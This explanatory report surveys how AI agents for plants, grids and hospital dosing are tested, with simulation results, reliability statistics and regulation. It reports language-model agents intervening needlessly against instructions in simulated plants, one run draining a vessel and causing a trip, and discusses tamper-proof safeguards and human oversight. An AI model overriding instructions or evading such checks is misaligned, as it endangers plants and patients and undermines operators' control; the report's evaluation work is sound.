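ENEOS formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the controller had cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, this refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so it isn't a 40% cut for the whole plant. The announcement gives no tonnages and doesn't describe the period of manual control used for comparison. Both companies also have an interest in the result.

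There is less evidence that product quality improved. Yokogawa (2022) stressed that the column made only good product during the 35 days, but according to the article in Chemical Processing, this was the same as in average periods of normal operation. The main gains were therefore probably in energy and operators' time.

An ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference that, by 2026, the controller had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. By the rule of three, four years without a problem is still compatible with a rate of one every 16 months or so. That rate would be alarming for a safety system, but the plant's interlocks would still work if this controller failed.

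The controller handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year, which is good evidence of flexibility within its one job. The evidence that it can handle a modified plant is weaker. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could stay in use after engineers made changes during a maintenance shutdown. But in its later account, Yokogawa says that a new, more stable version started up in April 2022, after the shutdown that ended the 35-day test. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, or the old model may have been replaced even though it was still usable.

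Scaling up takes a lot of engineering. The first project took 18 months for two valves, and a different column would need its own simulator and checks. But Yokogawa (2025) reports that several coordinated controllers now run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In initial results, the process used 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. A detailed evaluation is still under way.

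### Language models on a simulated chemical plant

A language-model agent might respond to faults that nobody trained it for, because it can read alarms, equipment lists and written procedures. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that control engineers have used as a test problem since 1993. When an alarm sounds, or every two hours, the agent reads a summary of the plant's state and returns a diagnosis and one action. It can change nine targets, switch on ready-made control loops, start one of four written procedures, do nothing or shut the plant down, but it can't move a valve directly.

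Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, for 48 simulated hours. A run ends in a "trip" if the plant reaches a hard safety limit and halts. In five scenarios (15 runs), the right response was to do nothing.

| Supervisor | Trips in 39 runs | Runs with needless action (of 15) | Final diagnosis correct | Average production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controllers only | 15 | 0 | – | 754 |
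| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Nine scripted rules | 0 | 4 | 8% | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 67% | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 69% | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 38% | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 64% | 1,058 |

The language models did much better than the basic controllers alone, but full conventional control also prevented every trip, and so did just nine fixed rules. Full conventional control produced more than any of the models. In a study without those two comparisons, the models would have appeared to add a benefit that existing software already provides.

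The models were much better than the rules at diagnosis, which could help the people repairing the fault. Their worst failing was intervening unnecessarily, which they did in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no action, despite instructions to leave self-correcting disturbances alone. In one of these runs, GLM-5.2 made five changes to a plant that would have settled by itself, and the changes drained a vessel and caused a trip.

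Trip counts also don't measure how long the plant runs outside its limits. In a larger test without language models, the scripted rules avoided a trip in 191 of 192 runs, compared with 189 for full conventional control. But under the scripted rules, the plant spent about 11 times as many time steps outside its limits.

The agent's flexibility depended on what the engineers put in its summary. At first, Claude Sonnet 5 did not act on a request for a different product grade, leaving the product 13.6 percentage points off target. It acted on the request after Alhazmi added the gap between the target and actual grades to the summary, which already included both numbers.

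### Repairing a simulated grid

In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), an agent called GridDebugAgent uses the grid simulator PandaPower to try to bring a faulty electricity network back within its operating limits. It fully repaired 17 of 39 scenarios and cut total limit violations from 497 to 237. A repair counts only if a fresh simulation finds no violations, regardless of what the agent reports.

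The agent did worse as networks grew. It repaired 62% of scenarios on a network with 14 connection points, 46% with 30 and 23% with 57. Each network had only 13 scenarios, so chance may explain some of the decline. But the average number of tool calls also rose from 13 to 42.5, and the agent began to run out of permitted steps. All three networks were far smaller than national grids, which have thousands of connection points.

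*Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a team of agents that tries out its changes in an isolated copy of the network and reverses them if they fail. It reports that the agents do particularly well in complex situations that challenge traditional optimisation methods. Testing that claim requires a direct comparison with conventional software, because grid operators already have such software and Alhazmi's results show how much the choice of comparator can affect the findings. Two specialised tests from June 2026, *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) and *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), may make such comparisons easier.

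None of these studies let an agent act on a working plant or grid. The closest examples that Alhazmi cites are laboratory-scale. One group of agents supervised a temperature loop, and another dealt with a clogged pipe in a mixing module.

### Propose, check, override

Most of these systems share a design that *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes for process plants. The agent proposes an action, and separate software checks it against rules or a simulation before it takes effect. In a plant, the independent safety system can still override the action.

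Safety checks on an AI's decisions can be very strong on a power network. In *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026), a language model sets policy for a simulated market in which neighbours trade electricity. Software then calculates the resulting power flows. If any voltage would be more than 5% from its normal value, or any line would overload, the software scales all the trades down by the same factor. To find the factor, it first tries halving every trade, then tries three-quarters of the original size if that is safe or a quarter if it isn't, and continues narrowing the range in this way. Ten tries narrow the answer to about 0.1%. This keeps the simulated network within its limits whatever policy the model sets, but one overloaded line can reduce everybody's trades.

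Actions in a chemical plant are harder to check because their effects can take hours to appear. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared several checks on a simulated reactor and distillation column, which had 11 automatic safety functions that the agent couldn't bypass. With no agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. The table gives the number of stops with four fairly small language models.

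| Check on the agent's proposals | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the command is valid | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by the same language model | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 30-minute simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Each scenario ran only once per setup, so differences of one or two stops mean little. Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest model, improved most clearly under the fixed rules, but this may not be because the rules blocked bad actions. Without the rules, the model did nothing when a pump failed. Having to complete a structured record for each action may have prompted it to start the spare pump.

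Checks made more difference in a separate test where GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes. The plant stopped in nine scenarios with only the basic check, five with the simulation check and 11 with review by the same language model. In one scenario, the agent lowered the target level of a leaking drum, which drained it faster. The plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began, but would have run for 36 minutes if the agent had done nothing. The simulation check led to a plan that cut the plant's throughput and kept the drum from running dry until the leak ended.

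Comparing these systems with "no agent" makes them all look better than they should, because "no agent" means that nobody is at the controls. Twelve of the 20 scenarios include a failed pump with a working spare, which an operator would normally start and a simple automatic switch might start too.

Vyas and Mercangöz also paused the simulated plant while the agent computed its response. In the simulation, the plant stopped about seven minutes after the failure of the pump that returns liquid to the column. Detecting this fault took up to two minutes in a separate test, which leaves about five minutes to respond. With the simulation check, an average decision took two minutes with GPT-5 nano, 5.6 minutes with Qwen3 8B and nearly seven with Mistral 7B. On a running plant, decisions from the last two models could easily have come too late, though faster hardware would help.

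Alhazmi's simulation check tested each action on its own, over only the next six hours. In the three runs where a language model caused a trip, every action that reached the plant had passed this check, but together the actions upset the liquid levels over a longer period. This happened even though the simulator was an exact copy of the plant and was given the disturbance in advance, advantages that no real simulator would have.

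The safety system also has limits. It can signal a valve to open but can't free one that is stuck. An emergency shutdown may prevent an explosion, but it stops production and creates other risks.

### What the safeguards cost in flexibility

Each safeguard makes the agent's behaviour easier to predict by limiting what it can do. Yokogawa's controller, an extreme case, adjusts only two valves, so engineers could study its behaviour closely before giving it control, but it can't diagnose a broken pump. Alhazmi's agent could respond to many more faults, but only with actions that engineers had prepared. The engineers deserve some of the credit for its recoveries, because their control loops were capable of restoring the plant to normal operation.

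Alhazmi roughly measured the trade-off in a pilot with four scenarios. With a cautious gate meant to stop needless interventions, the agent ran the plant without handing over to an operator 41% of the time, down from 100% without the gate. If that held in practice, the plant would need an operator available more than half the time, and much of the promised saving in labour would disappear.

Handing over control is sometimes the right decision. In four of the *OperAItor* scenarios, the condenser lost most of its cooling, and no single action tested could keep the plant within its limits. An agent that recognised this and called for help would have done well, but a score based on continued production would count the resulting shutdown as a failure.

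### What industrial users need to measure

*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) argues that general benchmarks leave out things that matter in heavy industry. It cites a review of 15 agent benchmarks, of which 13 scored only success or failure. None scored safety or security, and none included cost in its main results.

Benchmarks don't measure response time against a stated limit. Averages aren't enough, because an agent that usually answers in one minute but sometimes takes ten may respond too late in an emergency. Benchmarks also don't test whether an agent fails safely or follows site safety procedures, such as locking a machine's power off before somebody repairs it. They also omit the audit trail, which investigators need to reconstruct which data the agent saw, which tools it used and who approved the action. Users also need to know the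 full cost of each decision, including the time people spend checking it.

Guerin and colleagues' prototype answers dispatchers' questions at a working mine. It took between 70 and 130 seconds to answer each of four sample queries, at a median cost of 36 cents in model fees. That is fast enough for a weekly performance review but far too slow for a runaway conveyor, so the design leaves split-second control to conventional equipment. If a dispatcher who earns $60 an hour spends five minutes checking an answer, that adds $5 to the cost, about 14 times the median fee.

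The prototype had no comparison group, so it doesn't yet provide the missing measurements. Its automatic check against health and safety rules has been designed but not built, so for now protection depends on settings that send dangerous or irreversible actions to a person.

Al-Refai and colleagues found similar gaps in power systems, vehicles, high-performance computing and communication networks. In all four fields, agents lacked safety guarantees that would hold under unfamiliar conditions or deliberate attack, and researchers had no standard way to evaluate trustworthiness. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend directly measuring properties such as compliance with policy and drift from the original goal, because an agent can get a successful result while breaking policy or drifting from its goal. For a plant, testers could feed the agent a false sensor reading and record whether it noticed,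 whether it stayed within its authority and how quickly it handed over control.

### Official guidance

Operational technology is the computers and networks that run physical equipment. In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and partners in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether each use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. The guidance isn't binding, so it doesn't require a plant to pass a test before connecting an agent.

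Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry had earlier produced guidelines for evaluating the reliability of AI in plant safety, and managers from both sides of the Yokkaichi project had served on the committee that wrote them. The ministry also subsidised the 35-day test. Yokkaichi already met much of the 2025 principles: it had a long period of human review, limits outside the AI's control and a conventional system to fall back on. Applying the principles to a language-model agent would be harder, because its operators would have to define safe behaviour for a much wider range of situations.

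## What a fair assessment would require

Plant operators who follow the official guidance still have to design their own tests, and so do hospitals. Suppose a hospital is considering an agent that reads each new blood test and adjusts medication orders to match the patient's kidney function. Many medicines leave the body through the kidneys, so an ordinary dose can build up to a harmful level if a patient's kidneys weaken. Doctors and pharmacists now correct the dose themselves when they notice the test result.

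The hospital and its figures are invented. The agent would make about 100 changes a day, or 36,500 a year, for about 10,000 patients. At present, each year 100 of those patients suffer an avoidable injury from a wrong dose, usually because nobody corrected it in time.

### The job and the comparison

The hospital first writes down the operating domain, which covers 30 named medicines for adults on general wards who have had a kidney test in the past 24 hours. It excludes children, pregnant women, and patients in intensive care or on dialysis. If the record lacks a recent test or the patient's weight, the agent must pass the case to a pharmacist. Testers should count a failure to do so as an error even if the dose turns out to be right.

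The autonomy level comes next. At first the agent will only propose changes, and a pharmacist will approve or reject each one. The hospital hopes to let the agent act alone later, but that will need separate evidence.

The agent should be compared with current practice on the same wards, with their usual staff and software, including at night and on weekends. It would look too dangerous beside an ideal pharmacist and too good beside no review. The hospital should also test a simple dosing calculator, since fixed rules were a strong competitor to language models in Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant.

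### Outcomes and hazards

The hospital names its outcomes before it collects any data, so that nobody can pick a favourable one afterwards. The main outcome is avoidable drug injuries, as judged by reviewers who don't know which patients had the AI agent. The share of doses that match the guidelines is easier to count, but it is only a proxy. In Kenya, clinicians' notes improved much more clearly than their patients' health.

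The list of harms should include doses that are too low, since an underdosed antibiotic can leave an infection untreated. It should also include harm outside the agent's job. For example, staff may stop watching for kidney problems, even in patients the agent doesn't cover, because they assume it will catch them.

To find the hazards, pharmacists and engineers go through the agent's work step by step, asking what would happen if a value were wrong, missing, out of date or from another patient's record, or if the agent acted twice. For example, an agent that restarts after a network failure might halve a dose it has already halved. The team then rates each hazard by severity and sets a limit on how often the agent's changes may cause it.

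| Severity | Example | Limit per change | Changes needed without a single case | Time at 100 changes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | An unnecessary blood test | 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| Moderate | A longer hospital stay | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days |
| Severe | Permanent hearing loss | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 years |
| Fatal | A lethal overdose | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 820 years |

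The figures in the fourth column are calculated with the rule of three at 95% confidence. To show that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 changes, the hospital needs about 3,000 changes without that harm.

An agent can meet the limit and still fail this test. One that causes moderate harm once in 2,000 changes, half the rate the limit allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 changes without a case. The hospital can allow for this by deciding in advance to accept one case in a test of about 4,700 changes, or two in about 6,300. If it extends the test only after seeing a failure, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

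### Tests before the agent affects patients

In the cheapest test, the hospital takes 500 past cases with known correct doses and creates six versions of each: the original and one each with a reworded note, a missing result, a different unit, an outdated weight and a laboratory system that fails halfway through. The agent runs each version five times, so that testers can measure consistency and robustness, as Princeton's researchers did on airline bookings.

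This gives 15,000 runs but only 500 different patients. Even if the agent gets every run right, the upper bound on its failure rate under the rule of three is 0.6% of patients, six times the limit for moderate harm. Replayed cases are useful for finding weaknesses, but they are poor evidence that a failure is rare.

Next, the hospital runs the agent alongside its staff for 30 days. The agent reads live records and chooses doses, but nobody on the wards sees its choices. Two pharmacists later compare them with the staff's doses, without knowing which came from the agent.

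Reviewers need to check the cases where the agent and the staff agree as well as those where they differ, because both could have made the same mistake, for instance by relying on the same wrong weight. Suppose the agent and the staff agree in 2,760 of 3,000 cases. If reviewers read a random 300 of those 2,760 and find no dangerous dose, as many as 1% of the 2,760, or about 28, could still be dangerous. A hospital that wants to claim that none of the 3,000 cases contains a dangerous dose has to check all of them, which takes each reviewer 100 hours at two minutes per case.

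Running an agent silently, with its output hidden from staff, exposes nobody to its mistakes, but it can't show how staff will react to the agent or whether patients will do better.

### Harms too rare to test for

No hospital can wait 820 years, and more ingenious statistics won't help much. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini derived the even odds of a second clean run as long as the first from a general formula. For an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a period t₀ without a failure, the chance of getting through a further period t is

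P(no failure) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 3,000 changes without a severe injury, such an observer would give the agent only a 3,000/39,500 chance, or about 8%, of getting through the next year's 36,500 changes without one. That is too pessimistic for a real hospital, which knows something about medicines and software, but the hospital's extra confidence comes from its prior beliefs, which it has to justify separately. Littlewood and Strigini show that to conclude after only a thousand hours of testing that the median time between failures is a million hours, someone must more or less believe it before testing begins.

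A supplier's good record elsewhere is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed. An agent that has worked in all eight hospitals that have used it would therefore have a 90% chance of working in a ninth, assuming the ninth is similar to the others.

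Finding and fixing faults also becomes slower as software improves, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system. By its 40th failure, testers had run it for 22 times its estimated average time between failures. By the 130th, the multiple had risen to 70, so each gain in reliability was taking proportionally more testing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired software for a long time.

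In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that the reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system. They rejected the idea, often attributed to the earlier paper, of a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000 uses. A nuclear protection program of a few lines, they wrote, is far easier to judge than an air traffic control network. Cheap computing now allows enormous simulated tests, but they noted that it is then uncertain whether the simulator and its answer key are right. A language-model agent is more like the air traffic network than the short program, and hospitals rarely have a complete answer key.

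### Limits outside the agent

The alternative is to arrange the work so that the agent doesn't need to be extremely reliable. The hospital can start by excluding from the agent's work the medicines most likely to kill with one wrong dose, such as the heart drug digoxin. This reduces the benefit somewhat, but it deals with most of the fatal row of the table without 30 million tests.

It can also restrict the agent to changing the doses of the remaining medicines, and have a separate program reject any dose above a fixed limit for the patient's weight and kidney function. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping safety functions in simple, separate systems like this, because engineers can examine them properly. If the program covers 29 medicines, five levels of kidney function and four weight bands, testers can check all 580 combinations. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the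 time went further and barred assessors from ever assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Plants that needed greater reliability had to add other protection.

The dose limit must also be kept where the agent can't change it. Bengio and colleagues report that Singapore's guidance on agents recommends running safeguards such as stop switches on infrastructure that the agent can't tamper with.

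Multiplying failure rates is valid only if the protections fail independently. Suppose the dose limit stops 99% of dangerous doses when the record is correct. If every dangerous dose came from the agent's own mistakes, only 1% would get through. But if 5% of them arise because somebody typed the wrong weight into the record, the dose limit misses all of those, because it relies on the same weight. About 6% of dangerous doses then get through (0.95 × 1% + 5%), roughly six times as many.

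### Measuring the pharmacists

The last protection is the pharmacist who approves each change. The value of this approval depends on how many errors the pharmacist catches, though hospitals often treat human approval as if it made a system safe. The hospital can measure how many errors pharmacists catch by planting known errors among the agent's proposals. If a pharmacist approves a planted error, software cancels it before a nurse can give the medicine.

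The planted errors should be rare. A pharmacist who finds ten a day will become more suspicious than usual, so the test will overstate the normal catch rate. At one a day, planting 100 errors takes just over three months. If the pharmacists catch 60, the catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The hospital should also compare catch rates on quiet mornings and at the end of busy shifts, and repeat the test after six months, when the staff have got used to the agent.

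Bengio and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who see many confirmation requests begin to accept them without looking. In responses to a consultation by NIST, the American standards agency, the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both described it as a core weakness. In Anthropic's data, however, experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been paying attention in a different way, which a count of approvals alone would not show.

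The hospital must also count the correct changes that pharmacists reject. Suppose the agent gets 20 of 3,000 doses wrong. The pharmacists catch 12 of these but replace 15 correct doses with wrong ones. Patients then receive 23 wrong doses, three more than if nobody had checked.

### A safety case in three links

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The hospital might claim that the agent causes severe injury in fewer than 1 in 100,000 changes when it is used on the hospital's general wards and pharmacists approve each change. To support this claim, it would argue that a severe injury requires three things to go wrong in turn.

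| What has to go wrong | Evidence | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes a dangerous dose | None in 3,000 silent cases, all checked | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| The dose limit lets it through | Tests of every combination, and a review of past errors in records | 6% |
| The pharmacist approves it | 40 of 100 planted errors missed | 40% |

Multiplying the three rates gives about 1 in 42,000, so the claim fails. The hospital learns this before anyone is hurt, and could extend the silent run to 90 days. If all 9,000 cases were clean, the first rate would fall to 1 in 3,000 and the result to 1 in 125,000. Even if pharmacists really miss half of the errors, the result would be 1 in 100,000, which is at the limit.

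The doses that get past the limit mostly come from wrong records, and pharmacists see those same records, so they may catch far fewer of these errors than the 60% they caught overall. The planted errors should therefore be mainly of this kind. The 5% share of wrong records is also open to doubt, because it is based on errors that somebody noticed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wanted engineers to express such doubts as probabilities, so that a safety claim always comes with a stated level of confidence.

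The same arithmetic applies to giving the agent more autonomy. Without the pharmacist, the third row no longer applies, and meeting the limit takes 18,000 clean cases instead of 9,000. Checking that many takes six months, and the hospital can collect the second half while pharmacists are still approving each change. Dangerous proposals that pharmacists reject must count as the agent's failures, or the record will understate how often it fails.

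### Widening autonomy and counting afterwards

When the hospital introduces the agent, it should choose at random which wards get it first, so that the remaining wards provide a fair comparison. To reliably detect a fall in injuries from 1% of patients to 0.7%, the comparison would need about 17,000 patients in each group, and more after accounting for similarities between patients on the same ward. Even 17,000 per group would take one hospital more than three years, but ten hospitals together could do it in about four months.

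The hospital then extends autonomy to one group of medicines at a time, as Utah now requires for prescription renewals. It also needs rules for reducing autonomy. Bengio and colleagues describe a scheme from Amazon's cloud business in which a system automatically loses autonomy when monitors detect a security problem. The hospital could do the same after any severe injury, or after a month with 16 or more avoidable injuries. It now averages just over eight a month, and at that rate 16 or more would occur by chance in only about 1% of months.

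Reviewers would keep counting errors for as long as the agent is in use. Every month, they would read a random sample of changes that nobody complained about, since complaints miss errors that nobody noticed. An agent that keeps memories of earlier cases may also stop behaving like the agent that passed the tests, even without an update. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports.

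### Standards, and what happens when the model changes

Engineers and doctors have already written standards for parts of this process. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4. At level 4, a function that runs continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The standard's main contribution is to match the strictness of the engineering to the risk. It suits the dose limit better than the agent, because engineers are supposed to check software against a specification, and nobody can specify the right response to every note a doctor might write.

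Even for ordinary software, the link between good practice and reliability is weak. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at level 4, although according to another part of the standard, such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that engineers still hadn't agreed on how reliable a system is likely to be when its makers follow the recommended practices.

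ISO 21448, written for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. An agent creates such a hazard if it reads a weight of 150 correctly but mistakes pounds for kilograms. Al-Refai and colleagues apply the standard's approach to agents. Developers must define the operating domain, detect when the system has left it and switch to a safe fallback. This is harder with language than with roads, because a car can measure rain, but a note reading "usual dose, as agreed with family" may be outside the domain without any obvious sign. Pausing isn't always a safe fallback either, because the patient stays on the old dose.

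UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is the closest to the hospital's approach. Koopman, whose warnings about driverless-car statistics also apply here, led the work on it. Developers must write a safety case, have it independently assessed and keep checking its assumptions once the product is in use. The standard sets no pass mark, so the outcome depends heavily on the assessor.

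The clinical guidelines set out what researchers must report. DECIDE-AI covers small, early studies in real clinics, where researchers must report how clinicians used the system, what errors occurred and how the system changed during the study. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials, where they must report which version they tested, how they handled poor or missing data, how people and the AI worked together and what mistakes it made. A study can follow either guideline fully and still find that the system is useless. DECIDE-AI was also written for decision support. For an agent, researchers need to report the scaffold, tools and permissions as part of the version, as well as the model.

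Replacing the model makes all of these requirements harder to meet. The hospital needs 90 days to collect 9,000 clean cases. If its supplier changes the model every three months, each version will be replaced as soon as it passes. The hospital can insist on keeping one version for a year, but it may then miss improvements.

A better plan is to save the 9,000 checked cases and run each new model on them, which takes hours instead of months. Engineers can then compare the old and new models case by case and examine any dose that got worse. The evidence about the dose limit still applies because the limit hasn't changed, but the evidence about the pharmacists may not, because they could approve more errors from a model that explains itself more persuasively. The saved cases also become outdated, and a supplier that sees them could tune its model to them. So the new model still needs a shorter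 silent run and a new set of planted errors before it takes over.

Al-Refai and colleagues want a graded certification system for agents that can be reused across fields, like the systems in aviation and car-making. With it, each hospital would not need to invent its own method. But two of the three links in the safety case depend on local records and pharmacists, which a certificate for the agent alone would not cover.

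### Who should carry the burden of proof

This testing takes time, and errors in current practice will hurt some people in the meantime. The best-known argument against waiting comes from driving. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reports that in 2016 Mark Rosekind, then the chief American road safety regulator, said 35,200 people had died on the country's roads the year before. If every car had been 10% safer, about 3,500 of those people would have lived.

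In a 2017 RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used a model to compare allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the early policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. The early policy saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the short-term scenarios and in all the long-term ones.

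This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but a weaker one for deploying an unproven system, because the early policy assumes that the cars are 10% safer. An improvement of that size is hard to confirm. In the hospital, reliably detecting a 10% fall in injuries would take about 155,000 patients in each group, or three years' work for ten hospitals. When deciding, a regulator will usually know only that the system may be somewhat better and may be worse.

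The opposing view is that an unproven system moves risk onto people who never accepted it. A pedestrian doesn't choose to share the road with a driverless car, and a sleeping patient can't refuse an automated dose. A fall in total harm doesn't fully answer this objection. If injuries drop from 100 a year to 90, but 30 of the 90 happen to patients who would have been safe under the old system, those patients have been harmed for everyone else's benefit. They may well be the people with the least complete medical records, such as recent immigrants or those who often change doctors. But opponents have to admit that patients never agreed to the risks of tired doctors and missed blood tests either.

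Some of the disagreement is about facts. Suppose the hospital could skip its 90-day silent run. Current practice injures about 25 patients in three months. If the agent would cut injuries by 10%, waiting leads to 2.5 more injuries. If the agent has a serious flaw that would triple injuries, waiting prevents 50. Assuming the silent run would expose the flaw, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of such a flaw is above about 5%. If the agent would instead halve injuries when it has no such flaw, waiting leads to 12.5 more, and the chance would have to be above 20%.

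People who favour speed should change their minds if serious flaws turn out to be common in systems that passed their early tests, or if developers can learn as much from silent running as from real use. People who favour caution should change theirs if trials show large benefits for those who bear the risk, with no group worse off, and if the hospital can quickly detect and switch off a bad agent. For this agent, the case for the silent run is strong because a new system could easily have a 5% chance of a serious flaw, but there is little reason to wait until the agent is 75% better than the staff.

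Neither calculation determines how much risk is acceptable. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini argued that if society wants a system that engineers can't fully show to be safe, it should openly set a less demanding safety target, at least at first. That is a social and political decision, and engineers shouldn't disguise it by claiming more than their evidence can prove.

### What governments require

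The Australian Government has some of the most specific rules for testing agents. An addendum to its technical standard for AI requires government agencies to evaluate agents continuously against four criteria. The first is how agents cope with unexpected inputs, including whether they stay within their permissions and how they perform as tasks become more complex. The second is whether they choose the right tools and give them accurate inputs, and whether the tools themselves are reliable and can recover from faults. The third covers the agent's surroundings, such as data sources and limits on access, and the fourth is whether the agent stores and retrieves memories accurately.

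This would catch many of the problems in the hospital example, such as the repeated halving of a dose. But the criteria include no pass mark and no comparison with current practice, so an agency could measure everything on the list without learning whether the agent was better than its staff. One item lets agents evaluate their own output in a second stage of reasoning. This is weak evidence of safety because many agents are poor at recognising their own failures.

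In Europe, the hospital's agent would probably fall under both medical device rules and the EU's AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that most medical AI needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. That requirement also makes it "high-risk" under the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk use. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs and let people override or stop them. A hospital could meet those requirements without knowing what share of errors its pharmacists catch.

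The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in use by then will be covered only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For many hospitals, then, whether the duties apply may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

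The rules may also become lighter. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where manufacturers can skip parts of the AI Act because medical-device law already gives equal protection. In December 2025, it proposed going further by making device law the main framework for medical AI. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has kept most of the reform, with some changes. A single set of rules would save manufacturers duplicated paperwork, but patients would benefit only if device assessors also tested agents in ways such as repeating runs and giving them unexpected inputs.

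In the United States, the FDA regulates software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that only advises clinicians, as long as they can review the basis for its advice themselves. An agent that changes doses on its own wouldn't qualify for the exemption. Many devices reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, so they are compared with that device rather than with current practice. Since late 2022, the law has let manufacturers get advance approval for planned changes and the tests that will accompany them. This works well for a defined update, but less well for a new general-purpose model whose differences nobody can list beforehand. Utah's pilot shows that a state can let an agent handle prescriptions without federal review.

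Someone other than the seller should run the decisive tests, whatever the law requires. Bengio and colleagues give outside evaluators the job of checking that agents meet the deployment criteria in realistic conditions. For the hospital, the evaluator should choose the test cases, plant the errors and publish the results even if they are bad. The hospital or a regulator should pay the evaluator, and the payment shouldn't depend on the outcome.

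Incident reports should also include denominators, so that readers can turn counts into rates. They should give the number of changes for each medicine and each version of the agent, how many cases the agent passed to staff, how many changes reviewers checked, and how the reviewers looked for harm. With those figures, ten hospitals could combine their records and collect 300,000 changes in ten months, instead of the eight years one hospital would need, if they all ran the same version.
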